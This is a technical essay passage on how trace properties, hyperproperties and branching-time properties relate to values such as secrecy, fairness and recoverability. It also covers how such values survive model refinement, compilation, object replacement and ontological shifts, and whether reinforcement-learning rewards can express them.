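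In the late-choice system, state 2 appears with b in one trace and with c in the other, so both actions must be available there. The method works for any system in which every state has a next step. The pairs of neighbouring entries in the traces are exactly the steps of the system, so we can rebuild the system from its set of traces and test it for BNDC or any other property. Clarkson and Schneider define the hyperproperty BNDC as the set of all trace sets that come from systems satisfying BNDC. They classify it as hyperliveness because, whatever an observer has seen so far, adding steps to the system can make it satisfy BNDC. They handle probabilities similarly, by including in each state the probability of each next state.

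Recording states also separates Machine A from Machine B, which has the hidden trap, because only Machine B has traces that reach t. A history then determines the current state, as in Lamport's work on possibility, so "always recoverable" and the observer's possibility coincide.

But "always recoverable" is still not a trace property, because Machine A no longer satisfies it if we remove every trace that reaches home. The trace property "never enter t" does separate Machines A and B, but we can choose it only because we already know that t is a trap. If we gave t a step to g, the traveller could always get home, but the machine would still violate "never enter t".

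Clarkson and Schneider acknowledge that their encoding would fail if the states of a trace contained only labels, so it doesn't refute the contrast between the two classes on traces of labels. The encoding also makes trace equivalence stricter than bisimulation. The traffic light that keeps an unused record of odd and even cycles is bisimilar to an ordinary light, but the two have different traces once we record their states. "The light has exactly two red states" then becomes a hyperproperty, although bisimulation doesn't preserve it.

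### When the labels determine the state

The gap closes if the labels so far always determine the current state, even if they don't record it in full. A model is *deterministic* if it has one starting state and no state has two next states with the same label. By the result that goes back to Park, two deterministic models with the same traces are bisimilar. Joost Engelfriet's *Determinacy → (Observation Equivalence = Trace Equivalence)* (1985) covers the corresponding result for processes with silent steps. For models without silent steps, the proof is short. Given two deterministic models M and N with the same traces, we match a state of M with a state of N whenever the same finite sequence of labels leads to both.

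1. The starting states match, because the traces of both models begin with the same label. Any two matched states have the same label, namely the last one in the sequence that leads to them.
2. Suppose the sequence w leads to x in M and to y in N, and x has a step to a state x′ with label a. Then w followed by a is the beginning of a trace of M, and therefore also of a trace of N.
3. Since N is deterministic, w leads only to y. The run of N that produces w followed by a must pass through y and then step to a state y′ with label a. The same sequence leads to x′ and y′, so they match.
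4. The same argument works with M and N swapped, so the matching is a bisimulation.

Step 3 fails for Machine B because two blanks can lead to either s or t. Machine A is deterministic, so it isn't enough for only one of the models to be deterministic.

Among deterministic models, then, any condition that bisimulation preserves depends only on the set of traces, so there are no branching-time properties in the sense used here. The classes differ because of hidden nondeterminism, meaning choices whose results the labels don't show when they happen. Examples are the coin that someone tosses early and in secret, and the PIN that Bank B draws before issuing it.

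A model whose state is the complete record of an agent's actions and observations so far is deterministic, because the next entry in the record fixes the next state. Two such models with the same possible records are therefore bisimilar, so they satisfy the same branching-time properties. But the world can still contain a trap that the model lacks. If the record contains only what the postcards show, the model is the most favourable machine that fits the evidence, and it satisfies AG EF p even if the traveller is really in Machine B.

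Probabilities reveal part of the problem. Suppose each step from s in Machine B has probability 1/3. The record-based model then gives the traveller the correct chance of ever getting home, 1/2, but has no state in which she is trapped. Because the model has infinitely many states, "always recoverable" doesn't imply that she gets home with probability 1. To represent the trap, the record would need an entry that shows the loss when it happens, such as a daily check that the passport is in her bag.

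### Writing the possibility into the outcome

We can record the fact that we care about instead of the hidden state. We attach a new label r, meaning "home is still reachable", to exactly those states where EF p holds. Every state in Machine A gets the label, but the trap in Machine B doesn't. "r at every moment" is a trace property, and on correctly labelled models it holds exactly when p is always recoverable. A utility function on single histories can then subtract a point for every day without r.

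John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) makes the same kind of move in response to Diamond's example, in which a hospital tosses a coin for a kidney. If fairness makes the toss better, Broome argues, it belongs in the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, compare this to distinguishing a good that someone obtained honestly from the same good obtained dishonestly. Suppose a history is worth 10 if either patient gets the kidney by a fair toss and 8 if the hospital simply gives it to one of them. The expected value of the toss is then

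½ · 10 + ½ · 10 = 10

which is more than 8. This doesn't violate the independence axiom, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two gifts. Its outcomes are different ones. If unfair treatment also makes the loser's life go worse, even a utilitarian who adds up wellbeing can prefer the toss.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) discusses a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and he asks her to toss again. Machina answers that she can refuse because Benjamin has had his chance. Her preferences are about the whole plan, including the branch in which Benjamin would have won, and she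 shouldn't judge the rest of the plan as if it started now.

Suppose she values a plan by the smaller of the two children's chances, judged before the first toss. If she tosses once and accepts the result, each child has a chance of 1/2, so the plan is worth 1/2. If she tosses a second time if Abigail wins the first, and accepts that result, Abigail's chance falls to 1/4 and Benjamin's rises to 3/4, so the plan is worth 1/4.

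Broome's redescription gives the mother the same advice, since "Abigail got the treat by a fair toss" is already a good outcome and another toss wouldn't improve it. But Broome puts the value into each history, while Machina leaves the outcomes as they are and lets the value of what happens on one branch depend on the other branches. On Machina's account, the value therefore still belongs to the distribution over histories.

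### Does redescription leave anything to forbid?

Any condition on models can be turned into a trace property by labeling every trace with a complete description of the model it comes from. The trace property is then "the label describes a model that meets the condition", which each trace satisfies or violates by itself. Since this method works equally well for secrecy, recoverability and "the model has a prime number of states", the fact that it works for a particular value is no evidence that the value was about single histories all along.

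Decision theorists have a similar worry about preferences. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, trace it back to early critics such as Howard Raiffa, who complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky, who warned that without constraints the theory becomes empty. In one of their examples, from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when the largest isn't on offer. This violates the rule that removing an option she didn't choose shouldn't change her choice. If she is too polite ever to take the largest slice, we can remove the violation by describing her options as "the largest slice" and "the second largest". But if descriptions may mention which other slices were available, we can remove the violation for any guest, whether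 or not she is being polite.

Broome replies by limiting redescription. On his principle, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Getting a kidney by a fair coin toss plausibly differs in this way from getting it as a favour, but whether the coin is silver or copper makes no such difference. The theory can then still forbid some preferences, but only by relying on judgments about which preferences are reasonable as well as on consistency.

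Broome thinks this counts against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends that view. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so a different theory must judge whether the description is legitimate. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would also keep the expected utility rule and look for constraints on the utility function instead.

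James Dreier objects that Broome's principle may count too many choices as consistent. A guest who takes the smaller slice out of confusion hasn't chosen consistently just because a polite guest could have done the same. We could ask her whether politeness was her reason. Baccelli and Mongin think asking may settle the cake case, but they doubt that it works for the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the paradox, someone makes two choices about a draw from an urn with 100 balls, with prizes in millions of francs.

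| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because balls 12–100 pay the same for both options within each choice, so they shouldn't affect the decision, and the payoffs for balls 1–11 are the same in both choices. The usual redescription of drawing ball 11 with the riskier option in the first choice is "nothing, with regret", because the chooser could have had 100 for certain.

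Baccelli and Mongin find this incomplete. Someone who takes the safer option and then sees ball 5 might regret missing 500, so to be consistent we must label that outcome with regret too, and the verdict then depends on how the regrets balance. They also object that the redescription protects the theory's principle only by making it inapplicable, so that it no longer forbids Allais's choices but doesn't explain them either. When they fill in the details with existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can keep the principle or derive Allais's choices, but not both.

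### When the label is false

Even if a label describes something that it is reasonable to care about, it may be false. Suppose a modeller who doesn't know that t is a trap attaches r, "home is still reachable", to every state of Machine B. Its labelled traces are then the same as Machine A's, and both machines satisfy "r at every moment". To find the mistake, she would have to check

AG (r → EF p)

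which requires that home really is reachable wherever the label appears. This is a branching-time condition, true of the labelled Machine A and false of the labelled Machine B. The redescription has therefore turned the value into a trace property only by assuming that someone has already settled the branching-time question.

The label "won by a fair toss" has the same weakness. If the coin has two heads, Bob has no chance, but the history in which Ann wins can still have the label. Spiekermann argues in *Good Reasons for Losers* that equal chances beforehand aren't enough to justify a lottery to its losers, who are also owed a true statement that the result could easily have gone the other way. Like the label, this statement can be written into Ann's history even when it is false.

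### Value that depends on what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, agree with Broome that outcomes need fuller descriptions, but they think a theory should explain what about the toss makes one outcome fair and another unfair, not just label them that way. They extend Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. In their version, each of these ways specifies both what actually happens and what would have happened under other suppositions.

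Suppose the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney. The desirabilities here are only an illustration.

| What happens | What would have happened on tails | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the kidney | Ann would have got it | 10 |
| Bob gets the kidney | Bob would still have got it | 8 |

If the same holds with the patients swapped, the toss is worth 10 and giving the kidney to either patient is worth 8. These numbers are the same as before, but they now depend on who would have got the kidney rather than on an unexplained label. The same approach accounts for Allais's choices, because winning nothing can be worse for someone who would have won for certain if she had chosen differently.

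The economist Paul Samuelson argued against such preferences. If a coin lands heads, it can't also land tails, so what we would get on tails shouldn't affect our view of what we get on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument involves two assumptions. *Ethical actualism* holds that only what actually happens matters. *Separability* holds that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails. Someone who awards a point for each side of the coin on which Ann would get the kidney, whichever side comes up, accepts separability but rejects actualism.

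Within their framework, maximising expected utility requires both assumptions, but they deny that rationality requires either. They object that separability would also make beliefs about different suppositions independent of one another. Suppose exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and you are about to open the left one. If you learn that you would win by opening the right one, you can infer that the left one is empty. You could not make this inference if you had to treat what you would find in each box as independent.

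In a related paper, *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) concludes that the desirability of a counterfactual can't be reduced to the desirability of factual propositions. In the terms used here, value belongs to a history together with the histories that would have taken its place. A HyperLTL formula also refers to several traces at once, but it can only quantify over "every trace" or "some trace", whereas Bradley and Stefánsson's descriptions pick out a particular alternative. That kind of information was missing for Elm and Oak, the two colleges that differ only in whether the same applicant would have passed the other version of the exam.

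Philosophers disagree about whether there is always such a particular alternative. In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hajek disputes the view that if someone had tossed a coin 1,000 times, there is an exact number of heads that would have come up, and he lists Bradley and Stefánsson among those who have defended versions of this view. The dispute matters little for the kidney, because the hospital's rule settles who would have got it on tails, but it matters more for a traveller whose way home depends on the weather. Perhaps there is no fact about whether she *would* have got home if she had set out on Tuesday, but it may still be true that she *could* have. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a more general version of their model that doesn't assume a single alternative.

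In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson also treat a chance of a good as a good in itself, with diminishing value, so going from no chance to a half chance adds more value than going from a half chance to certainty. If a half chance of the kidney is worth 0.6 of a kidney to each patient, tossing a coin provides a total value of 1.2 kidneys, while giving the kidney directly to one of them provides 1. This explains why someone who only wants to maximise total good might toss the coin. But each history must then record the patients' chances, and these records are correct only if the model's probabilities are correct.

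### Goods that need more than the actual history

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) that some goods require a benefit both as things actually are and across a range of ways they might have been. If a friend helps you move house but would have refused if it had been slightly less convenient, you have had her help but not her friendship. Similarly, a servant whose kind master never interferes with her isn't free if he could interfere whenever he liked. Flattering him may make interference less likely, but on Pettit's view it doesn't make her free. A high probability of the benefit is therefore not enough for Pettit, and he would not accept Lamport's view that a possibility matters little until we know how probable it is.

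If the range includes everything that could happen from the start, the servant is free only if the trace property "the master never interferes" holds on every trace of the model. Her actual history can satisfy that property even if another trace violates it, so we can't tell from her history alone whether she is free.

If the range includes only what could still happen from now on, freedom can depend on the branching. Let a blank label mean that the master is leaving the servant alone, and let p mean that he has permanently taken control of her life. In Machine A, he can do this at any quiet moment. In Machine B, a court may also secretly take this power away from him, which puts the machine in state t. "She may become free" is EF AG ¬p, the negation of "always recoverable". It is true of Machine B and false of Machine A, although they have the same visible histories.

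## Which of these values survive when the world model is replaced?

A property survives a change of model if the new model has it whenever the old one did. If the two models are bisimilar, every hyperproperty and branching-time property of their labels survives. Values that a transition system doesn't capture may not survive, such as counterfactual fairness, which differed between the bisimilar models of Elm and Oak. If the models have the same traces but aren't bisimilar, hyperproperties still survive, but "always recoverable" may not, because Machine A could be replaced by Machine B, which has a hidden trap.

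A new model seldom has exactly the same traces as the old one. It may rule out some behaviour the old model allowed, describe the world in different terms, or match the old model only approximately.

### Refinement

Engineers often start from a model that leaves many choices open and then settle them one at a time. Each such step is a *refinement*, meaning that the new model's traces are all among the old one's:

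Traces(new) ⊆ Traces(old)

Trace properties survive refinement. If every trace of the old model was allowed, so is every trace that remains.

Clarkson and Schneider show that secrecy may not survive refinement, using a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit h. The system satisfies generalized noninterference (GNI) because all four pairs of secret and output are possible. If a programmer implements the choice by always outputting h, only the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) remain. Both were possible before, so this is a refinement, but the output now reveals the secret. Always outputting 0 is also a refinement, and it preserves secrecy.

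The hyperproperties that survive every refinement are the *subset-closed* ones. A hyperproperty H is subset-closed if

T ∈ H and T′ ⊆ T together imply T′ ∈ H

Observational determinism is subset-closed because it only compares pairs of traces, and removing traces leaves fewer pairs to compare. GNI is not subset-closed, because for any two traces it requires a third, and a refinement can delete the third while keeping the other two. In the example, GNI requires (0,1) and (1,0) because (0,0) and (1,1) are present, but the programmer removed them.

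*Coinductive Proofs for Temporal Hyperliveness* (2025) explains that one can prove a "for every trace" claim on a larger set of traces than the system has, and a "there is a trace" claim on a smaller one. A simplified model that only adds traces, or only removes them, is therefore not enough for a condition that contains both kinds of claim.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that all hypersafety properties are subset-closed. If a refined system violates one, a finite set of its finite traces is enough to prove the violation. The original system can produce those traces too, so it already violated the property. Some subset-closed properties are not hypersafety. For example, "the clinic eventually notifies every patient" survives refinement, although no finite observation can refute it.

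Refinement can also delete options. If we remove the step from s to g in Machine A, the traveller stays abroad forever. The new machine satisfies every trace property that Machine A did, but home is no longer reachable even from the start. Other refinements help her. A machine that sends her home at the first step has only one of Machine B's traces, and she can always get home in that machine.

| Value | New model has the same traces | New model has fewer traces |
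|---|---|---|
| Trace properties | survive | survive |
| Observational determinism | survives | survives |
| Same decision for similar applicants | survives | survives |
| Noninference, GNI | survive | can be lost |
| Equal acceptance rates across equally weighted runs | survive | can be lost |
| Possible from the start (one starting state) | survives | can be lost |
| Always recoverable | can be lost | can be lost |

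One way around the problem is to refine the requirements instead of the system. In *pop-refinement*, from Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project*, a specification is a condition on whole programs. It might accept every program that computes a certain function and satisfies GNI. Each refinement step narrows the set of acceptable programs, so the final program still satisfies GNI. This protects everything the first specification requires or implies, but it doesn't protect properties its author forgot to include.

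### A change of vocabulary

A compiler replaces a source program with a target program in another language, and the two programs' traces may consist of different kinds of events. Abate, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation*, therefore start from a relation s ~ t, which holds when a target trace t counts as a translation of a source trace s. A compiler is correct for this relation if every trace of the target program translates some trace of the source program, which is refinement up to translation.

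They then translate the properties. A source property P gives a guarantee about the compiled program, and a target property Q gives a condition to check on the original:

guarantee(P) = { t : s ~ t for some s in P }

condition(Q) = { s : every t with s ~ t is in Q }

Abate and colleagues prove that the compiler's correctness is equivalent to each of two statements. The first is that, for every program and every property P, if the original program satisfies P, the compiled program satisfies guarantee(P). The second is that, for every program and every property Q, if the original program satisfies condition(Q), the compiled program satisfies Q.

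A translated property can hold of every trace or of none. In one example, source programs send nested pairs of numbers, while target programs send one number at a time, so the message ⟨4, ⟨6, ⟨5, 7⟩⟩⟩ becomes 4, 6, 5, 7. "Never send the number 4" carries over, but "never send this nesting" becomes a property that every target trace has, because 4, 6, 5, 7 could also come from ⟨4, 6⟩ followed by ⟨5, 7⟩. In another example, target programs can run out of memory and source programs can't. Any source trace could correspond to a target trace that runs out of memory, so nobody can establish "never runs out of memory" by reasoning about the source program alone.

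Correct compilation also carries over subset-closed hyperproperties, provided that we add all subsets of the translated trace sets. The translated hyperproperty can be weaker than the original. Suppose that a source program satisfies noninterference, and that its runs s₁ and s₂ have different secrets but look the same to a low observer. If a target trace is a source trace together with its running time, the translated condition allows the compiled program to have the traces (s₁, 42) and (s₂, 43), which an observer can tell apart by timing them. So noninterference carries over only against observers who can't measure time.

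Dividing time more finely can also change whether a hyperproperty holds. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) describes a program that branches on a secret. Both branches make the same sequence of changes to the output, but one first writes to an internal variable, so its output changes a step later. The program therefore violates the usual HyperLTL formula for observational determinism, which compares traces step by step. A model that hid the extra write and gave both branches the same number of steps would satisfy it. The paper also uses an extension of HyperLTL that lets one trace pause while another advances, and the program satisfies observational determinism when it is stated that way. Which version to carry over to a new world model depends on whether the observer can measure time.

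For GNI and other hyperproperties that aren't subset-closed, the compiled program must not lose any traces either. For programs that run alongside an attacker's code, Abate and colleagues require that for every attacker in the target language, there is one in the source language that makes the compiled program's traces exactly the translations of the original's. Working backwards from an arbitrary target hyperproperty also requires assuming that translating a target property to the source and back leaves it unchanged.

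These results relate whole traces, so they don't cover "always recoverable". If the labels stay the same and each trace's only translation is itself, Machine B is a perfect translation of Machine A.

### When something reacts to the replaced part

Sometimes we replace one component of a system and keep the rest. For example, the threads of a program often share an object such as a stack, a queue or a register (a single memory cell). The usual standard for such objects is *linearizability*, which requires each operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its call and its return. Programmers can then reason as if the object were *atomic*, performing each operation in one step. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) explains that this reasoning is sound for trace properties of the program that uses the object, but not for hyperproperties.

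*Hyperproperty-Preserving Register Specifications (Extended Version)* (Ben Shimon, Lahav and Shoham, 2024) gives a small example. One thread writes 1 and then 2 to a register and then tosses a fair coin whose sides are marked 1 and 2. A second thread reads the register. A scheduler, which sees everything that has happened so far, decides which thread moves next and tries to make the second thread read the value that the coin shows.

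With an atomic register, the scheduler succeeds at most half the time. When the coin lands, either the read has already taken effect and its value is fixed, or it hasn't and will return 2. Now suppose we use a register whose read operation loads the value twice and may return either result. The scheduler can make the values match every time:

1. It lets the reader load once after the first write, getting 1, and again after the second, getting 2.
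2. It waits for the coin.
3. It makes the read return whichever value matches.

Both registers are linearizable and allow the same sequences of calls, returns and coin results, but they differ in when the value of the read is settled. A scheduler that had to fix all its decisions in advance couldn't exploit this difference. One that reacts to the coin can do one thing after a 1 and another after a 2, as long as both are still possible at that point. The sets of traces it can produce therefore depend on where the histories divide. For a single scheduler, the condition "the values match at most half the time" concerns only the probabilities of its traces. "No scheduler can do better than half" is a branching-time condition on the system, since the two registers have the same traces and only one of them satisfies it. Attiya and Enea describe a similar leak in a linearizable stack, where a scheduler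 that sees a secret bit can make a low user's request for an item return that bit.

*Strong observational refinement* is a stricter notion. It requires that for every program and every scheduler of the new object, some scheduler of the old object produces exactly the same set of program traces. Any hyperproperty that holds under all schedulers of the old object then also holds under all schedulers of the new one. No weaker condition would guarantee this, because "this is one of the trace sets that a scheduler can produce with the old object" is itself a hyperproperty, and it survives only if the new object allows no other trace sets.

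For finite runs, Attiya and Enea prove that strong observational refinement holds exactly when there is a *forward simulation*, a one-way relative of bisimulation. From matched states, the old object must be able to reproduce each step of the new one with zero or more steps that show the same calls and returns. No forward simulation exists from the double-loading register to the atomic one. After both loads, the double-loading register can still return 1 or 2. The atomic register can return only the value it has already read, or only 2 if the read hasn't yet taken effect, so neither of its states matches.

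If the old object is atomic, a forward simulation exists exactly when the new one is *strongly linearizable*. This means we can assign to every finite run an order in which its operations took effect, so that continuing the run only adds operations to the end of that order. The double-loading register is not strongly linearizable because a read that returns 1 after the coin toss would have to go before the second write, which is already in the order.

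For infinite runs, forward simulation needs an extra condition. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021), in *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation*, consider two threads that each add a number to a shared counter. In their implementation, a thread has to start again if the other interferes at the wrong moment, so a scheduler can make both retry for ever. With an atomic counter, both always finish. A forward simulation still exists, because the atomic counter can match each failed attempt by taking no step. The paper therefore rules out simulations in which the old object stays still for ever while the new one keeps taking steps. Dongol, Schellhorn and Wehrheim (2022), in *Weak Progressive Forward Simulation is Necessary and Sufficient for Strong Observational Refinement*, found this slightly too strict. They allow the old object to stay still if it could itself keep taking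 internal steps for ever, and prove that the resulting condition is exactly what strong observational refinement requires.

Strong linearizability is often impossible to achieve. Ben Shimon and colleagues note that ABD, a well-known way to simulate shared memory on computers that exchange messages and may crash, isn't strongly linearizable, and that no method with similar guarantees is. But we can still compare an object that isn't strongly linearizable with a less idealised model. For an operation that reads a whole array, Attiya and Enea propose a model that takes several snapshots and may return any of them. This model is simpler than the real code but still lets the scheduler choose as late as it can in reality.

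Even two linearizable objects may not be interchangeable. In *A Forward Simulation-Based Hierarchy of Linearizable Concurrent Objects*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave computer-checked proofs that the time-stamped queue can simulate the Herlihy–Wing queue, but not the other way round. By Attiya and Enea's theorem, replacing the time-stamped queue with the Herlihy–Wing queue preserves all hyperproperties of finite runs, while the opposite replacement can lose some.

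### Approximate replacement

The total variation distance between two trace distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two. If that distance is at most ε, the expected value of a function that scores each history between 0 and 1 also differs by at most ε. If the scores span a range of a million, the expected value can differ by up to a million times ε.

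"Always recoverable" has no such protection. Take the version of Machine A in which the traveller stays or goes home with probability 1/2 each day, and add a trap that she falls into at the first step with probability ε. Otherwise she carries on as before. Writing D for the old trace distribution, the new one is

(1 − ε) · D + ε · (blank for ever)

For any set of traces S, the two probabilities differ by ε times the difference between D(S) and either 0 or 1, so by at most ε. The difference is exactly ε when S contains only the trace that is blank forever, since that trace has probability 0 under D. Yet AG EF p is true of the old machine and false of the new one, however small ε is. Two finite chains with identical trace distributions always agree on AG EF p, but they need not agree if their distributions differ even slightly.

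The same problem affects trace properties and hyperproperties. A tiny chance that two traffic lights are green together violates the trace property that they never are, and a program that copies a secret to the screen once in a billion runs violates observational determinism, a hyperproperty. Requirements that tolerate small differences are more likely to survive. If a traveller gets home with probability at least 0.95 in the old model and ε is 0.01, she gets home with probability at least 0.94 in the new one. If two secrets gave the same distribution of outputs in the old model, the probability of any output differs between them by at most 2ε in the new one.

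Differential privacy limits the ratio between an output's probabilities under two datasets that differ in one person's data, so a small difference in probability can still violate it. Suppose a survey publishes Ann's true answer under her name with a small probability ε. The output "Ann: yes" then has probability ε if her true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, which violates any finite limit on the ratio.

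The bound also applies to whole histories, not single steps. Suppose the old model gives the traveller a 1% chance of going home each day, and the new one adds a 1% daily chance of losing her passport. Each day's probabilities differ by only 0.01, but in the new model she is as likely to end up trapped as at home, so the trace distributions differ by 1/2.

### Carrying a utility function across

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asks what an agent should do if its goals refer to a model that it no longer believes. For example, an agent might have a goal about the movement of atoms and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms aren't basic. De Blanc assumes that the old utility function U gives a number to each state of the old model, and looks for a map φ that sends each new state x to a probability distribution over old states y. The new state's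 utility is then an average of old ones:

U_new(x) = Σ_y φ(y | x) · U(y)

De Blanc chooses φ by combining bisimulation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. A second map goes from old states to new ones. To predict the result of an action in the new model, one translates the current state into the old model, takes the action there and translates the result back. The method chooses the two maps that give the most accurate predictions of this kind, in both directions, and of the agent's sensor readings.

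In de Blanc's test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions and learns that there are really five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The best of ten runs of a simple search matched each end with its counterpart and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end kept its utility of 1, and every other position got 0.

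De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it isn't practical for large models. It also has a limit that better computation wouldn't remove. Suppose the traveller believes in Machine A and gives a utility of 1 to any state from which she can get home. Both s and g then have a utility of 1. She now learns that she is in Machine B. Whatever share q of the trap t the map assigns to s, the trap's utility is

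q · 1 + (1 − q) · 1 = 1

Every state in the old model has a way home, so no average of their utilities can reflect that t has none. It would be better to translate only the goal, "home", and recompute which new states can reach it, since t would then get a utility of 0.

A poor fit between the models doesn't reliably show that a value will be lost, either. The traffic light that keeps an unused record of odd and even cycles is bisimilar to an ordinary light, so replacing one with the other preserves both classes of property. But predictions that pass through the ordinary light's two states can't track the record, so they are inaccurate by de Blanc's measure.

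A utility function of single states can't express secrecy or fairness across runs, so the old utility function doesn't include them. One could instead state them as conditions on sets of histories and translate each history state by state. If every new history translates to an old one, observational determinism survives for the translated labels. For generalized noninterference (GNI) to survive, every old history would also need to be the translation of some new one; otherwise the new model might exclude the histories that kept the secret.

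## Can a learning agent be given such a value as its objective?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The usual objective is an average of scores for single runs, so it can reward a trace property but not most conditions that compare runs. Other objectives can express more of these conditions. Researchers have trained agents on HyperLTL formulas, but without a guarantee that the agents satisfy them.

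### The expected sum of rewards

The agent acts in a Markov decision process whose probabilities it doesn't know. A *reward function* R gives a number to each step, and it is *Markov* if that number depends only on the current state s, the action a and the next state. The value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

where E is the average over the runs that the policy produces, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Traces in this literature list every state and action, so they include what a visible label might hide.

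We can also score whole traces with any function u and take the average. If u is 1 for traces that satisfy a trace property and 0 for the rest, the average is the probability that the policy satisfies the property. Markov rewards can't always reproduce this probability. Suppose the traveller in Machine A goes home each day with probability ε and earns a reward of 1 when she does. For any positive ε, she eventually gets home with probability 1, but her expected reward is ε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is only 0.09 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. Other Markov rewards don't fix this, because J changes smoothly with ε, while the probability of getting home jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as ε is positive. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) uses such jumps to prove that LTL can express objectives that Markov rewards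 can't.

Even an arbitrary u cannot express conditions that relate traces to one another. Suppose an agent sees a secret bit h, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then shows 0 or 1 on a public display.

| Policy | Shows if h = 0 | Shows if h = 1 | Keeps the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Copy | 0 | 1 | no |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | no |

The first two policies together produce each combination of secret and display once, and so do the last two. Whatever u is, therefore,

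J(always 0) + J(always 1) = J(copy) + J(reverse)

and the two policies that keep the secret can't both score higher than the two that leak it. The cause is the same linearity that prevented an average over histories from favouring a fair coin toss.

A designer may need only one good policy, and a reward of 1 for showing 0 makes "always 0" the best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is a Markov reward that makes it the best. But they argue that this isn't enough, because a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. In the example, "copy" earns 1/2 and "always 1" earns 0, so a learner that doesn't find "always 0" can earn more by leaking the secret than by always showing 1.

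### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that maximising an expected sum of rewards can represent all goals. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of traces of fixed length. For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no suitable Markov reward. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going north is acceptable, as is always going east, but mixing the two is not. The secrecy example has the same structure.

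Abel and colleagues also gave polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tested one of these algorithms on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. A designer who is unsure which model of the world is correct may therefore be unable to write a single reward function that works for every model, even if she could write one for each.

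### Scoring the trace distribution or the policy

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 kinds of objective by the rankings of policies each can express. Four of them can be ordered so that each expresses every ranking the previous one can, and more.

| Kind of objective | Example that the kind above can't express |
|---|---|
| Expected sum of Markov rewards | |
| Expected score of the whole trace | the probability of getting home eventually |
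| Function of the trace distribution | how much the display depends on the secret |
| Function of the policy | what the agent would do in a state it never reaches |

For the secrecy example, a function of the trace distribution could be

− | Pr(shows 1 | h = 1) − Pr(shows 1 | h = 0) |

which is 0 for the policies that keep the secret and −1 for those that leak it. The difference inside the outer bars is itself an expected reward, and Gerlach and colleagues use similar rewards to compare the chances of reaching two targets. It is 1 for "copy", −1 for "reverse" and 0 for the other two. The policies that keep the secret are in the middle, and only a nonlinear step such as the absolute value puts them at the top. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a trace to have at least a 50% chance while not caring about any further increase. An expected score can't express this, because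 a score that favours the trace also rewards making it more likely.

A function of the policy can depend on more than the trace distribution. In Pettit's example, someone helps a friend move house. Suppose that helping is always convenient. One policy is to help whether or not it is convenient, and the other is to help only when it is. Both produce the same trace with probability 1, so every function of the trace distribution gives them the same score. A function of the policy can give 1 to the first and 0 to the second, and Pettit's view of friendship would require preferring the first. Abel and colleagues give an example with the same structure and point out that Silviu Pitis's axioms for rewards explicitly exclude such preferences.

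As with Machines A and B, the two cases have the same traces but differ in value. But a branching-time property depends on states that the model can reach, such as the trap in Machine B. Here the inconvenient day never comes, so the models that result from the two policies are bisimilar, and no branching-time property distinguishes them. The step from functions of the trace distribution to functions of the policy therefore does not correspond to the step from hyperproperties to branching-time properties. There is a closer parallel between the step from expected scores to functions of the distribution and the step from trace properties to hyperproperties.

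### Scoring the average or a few runs

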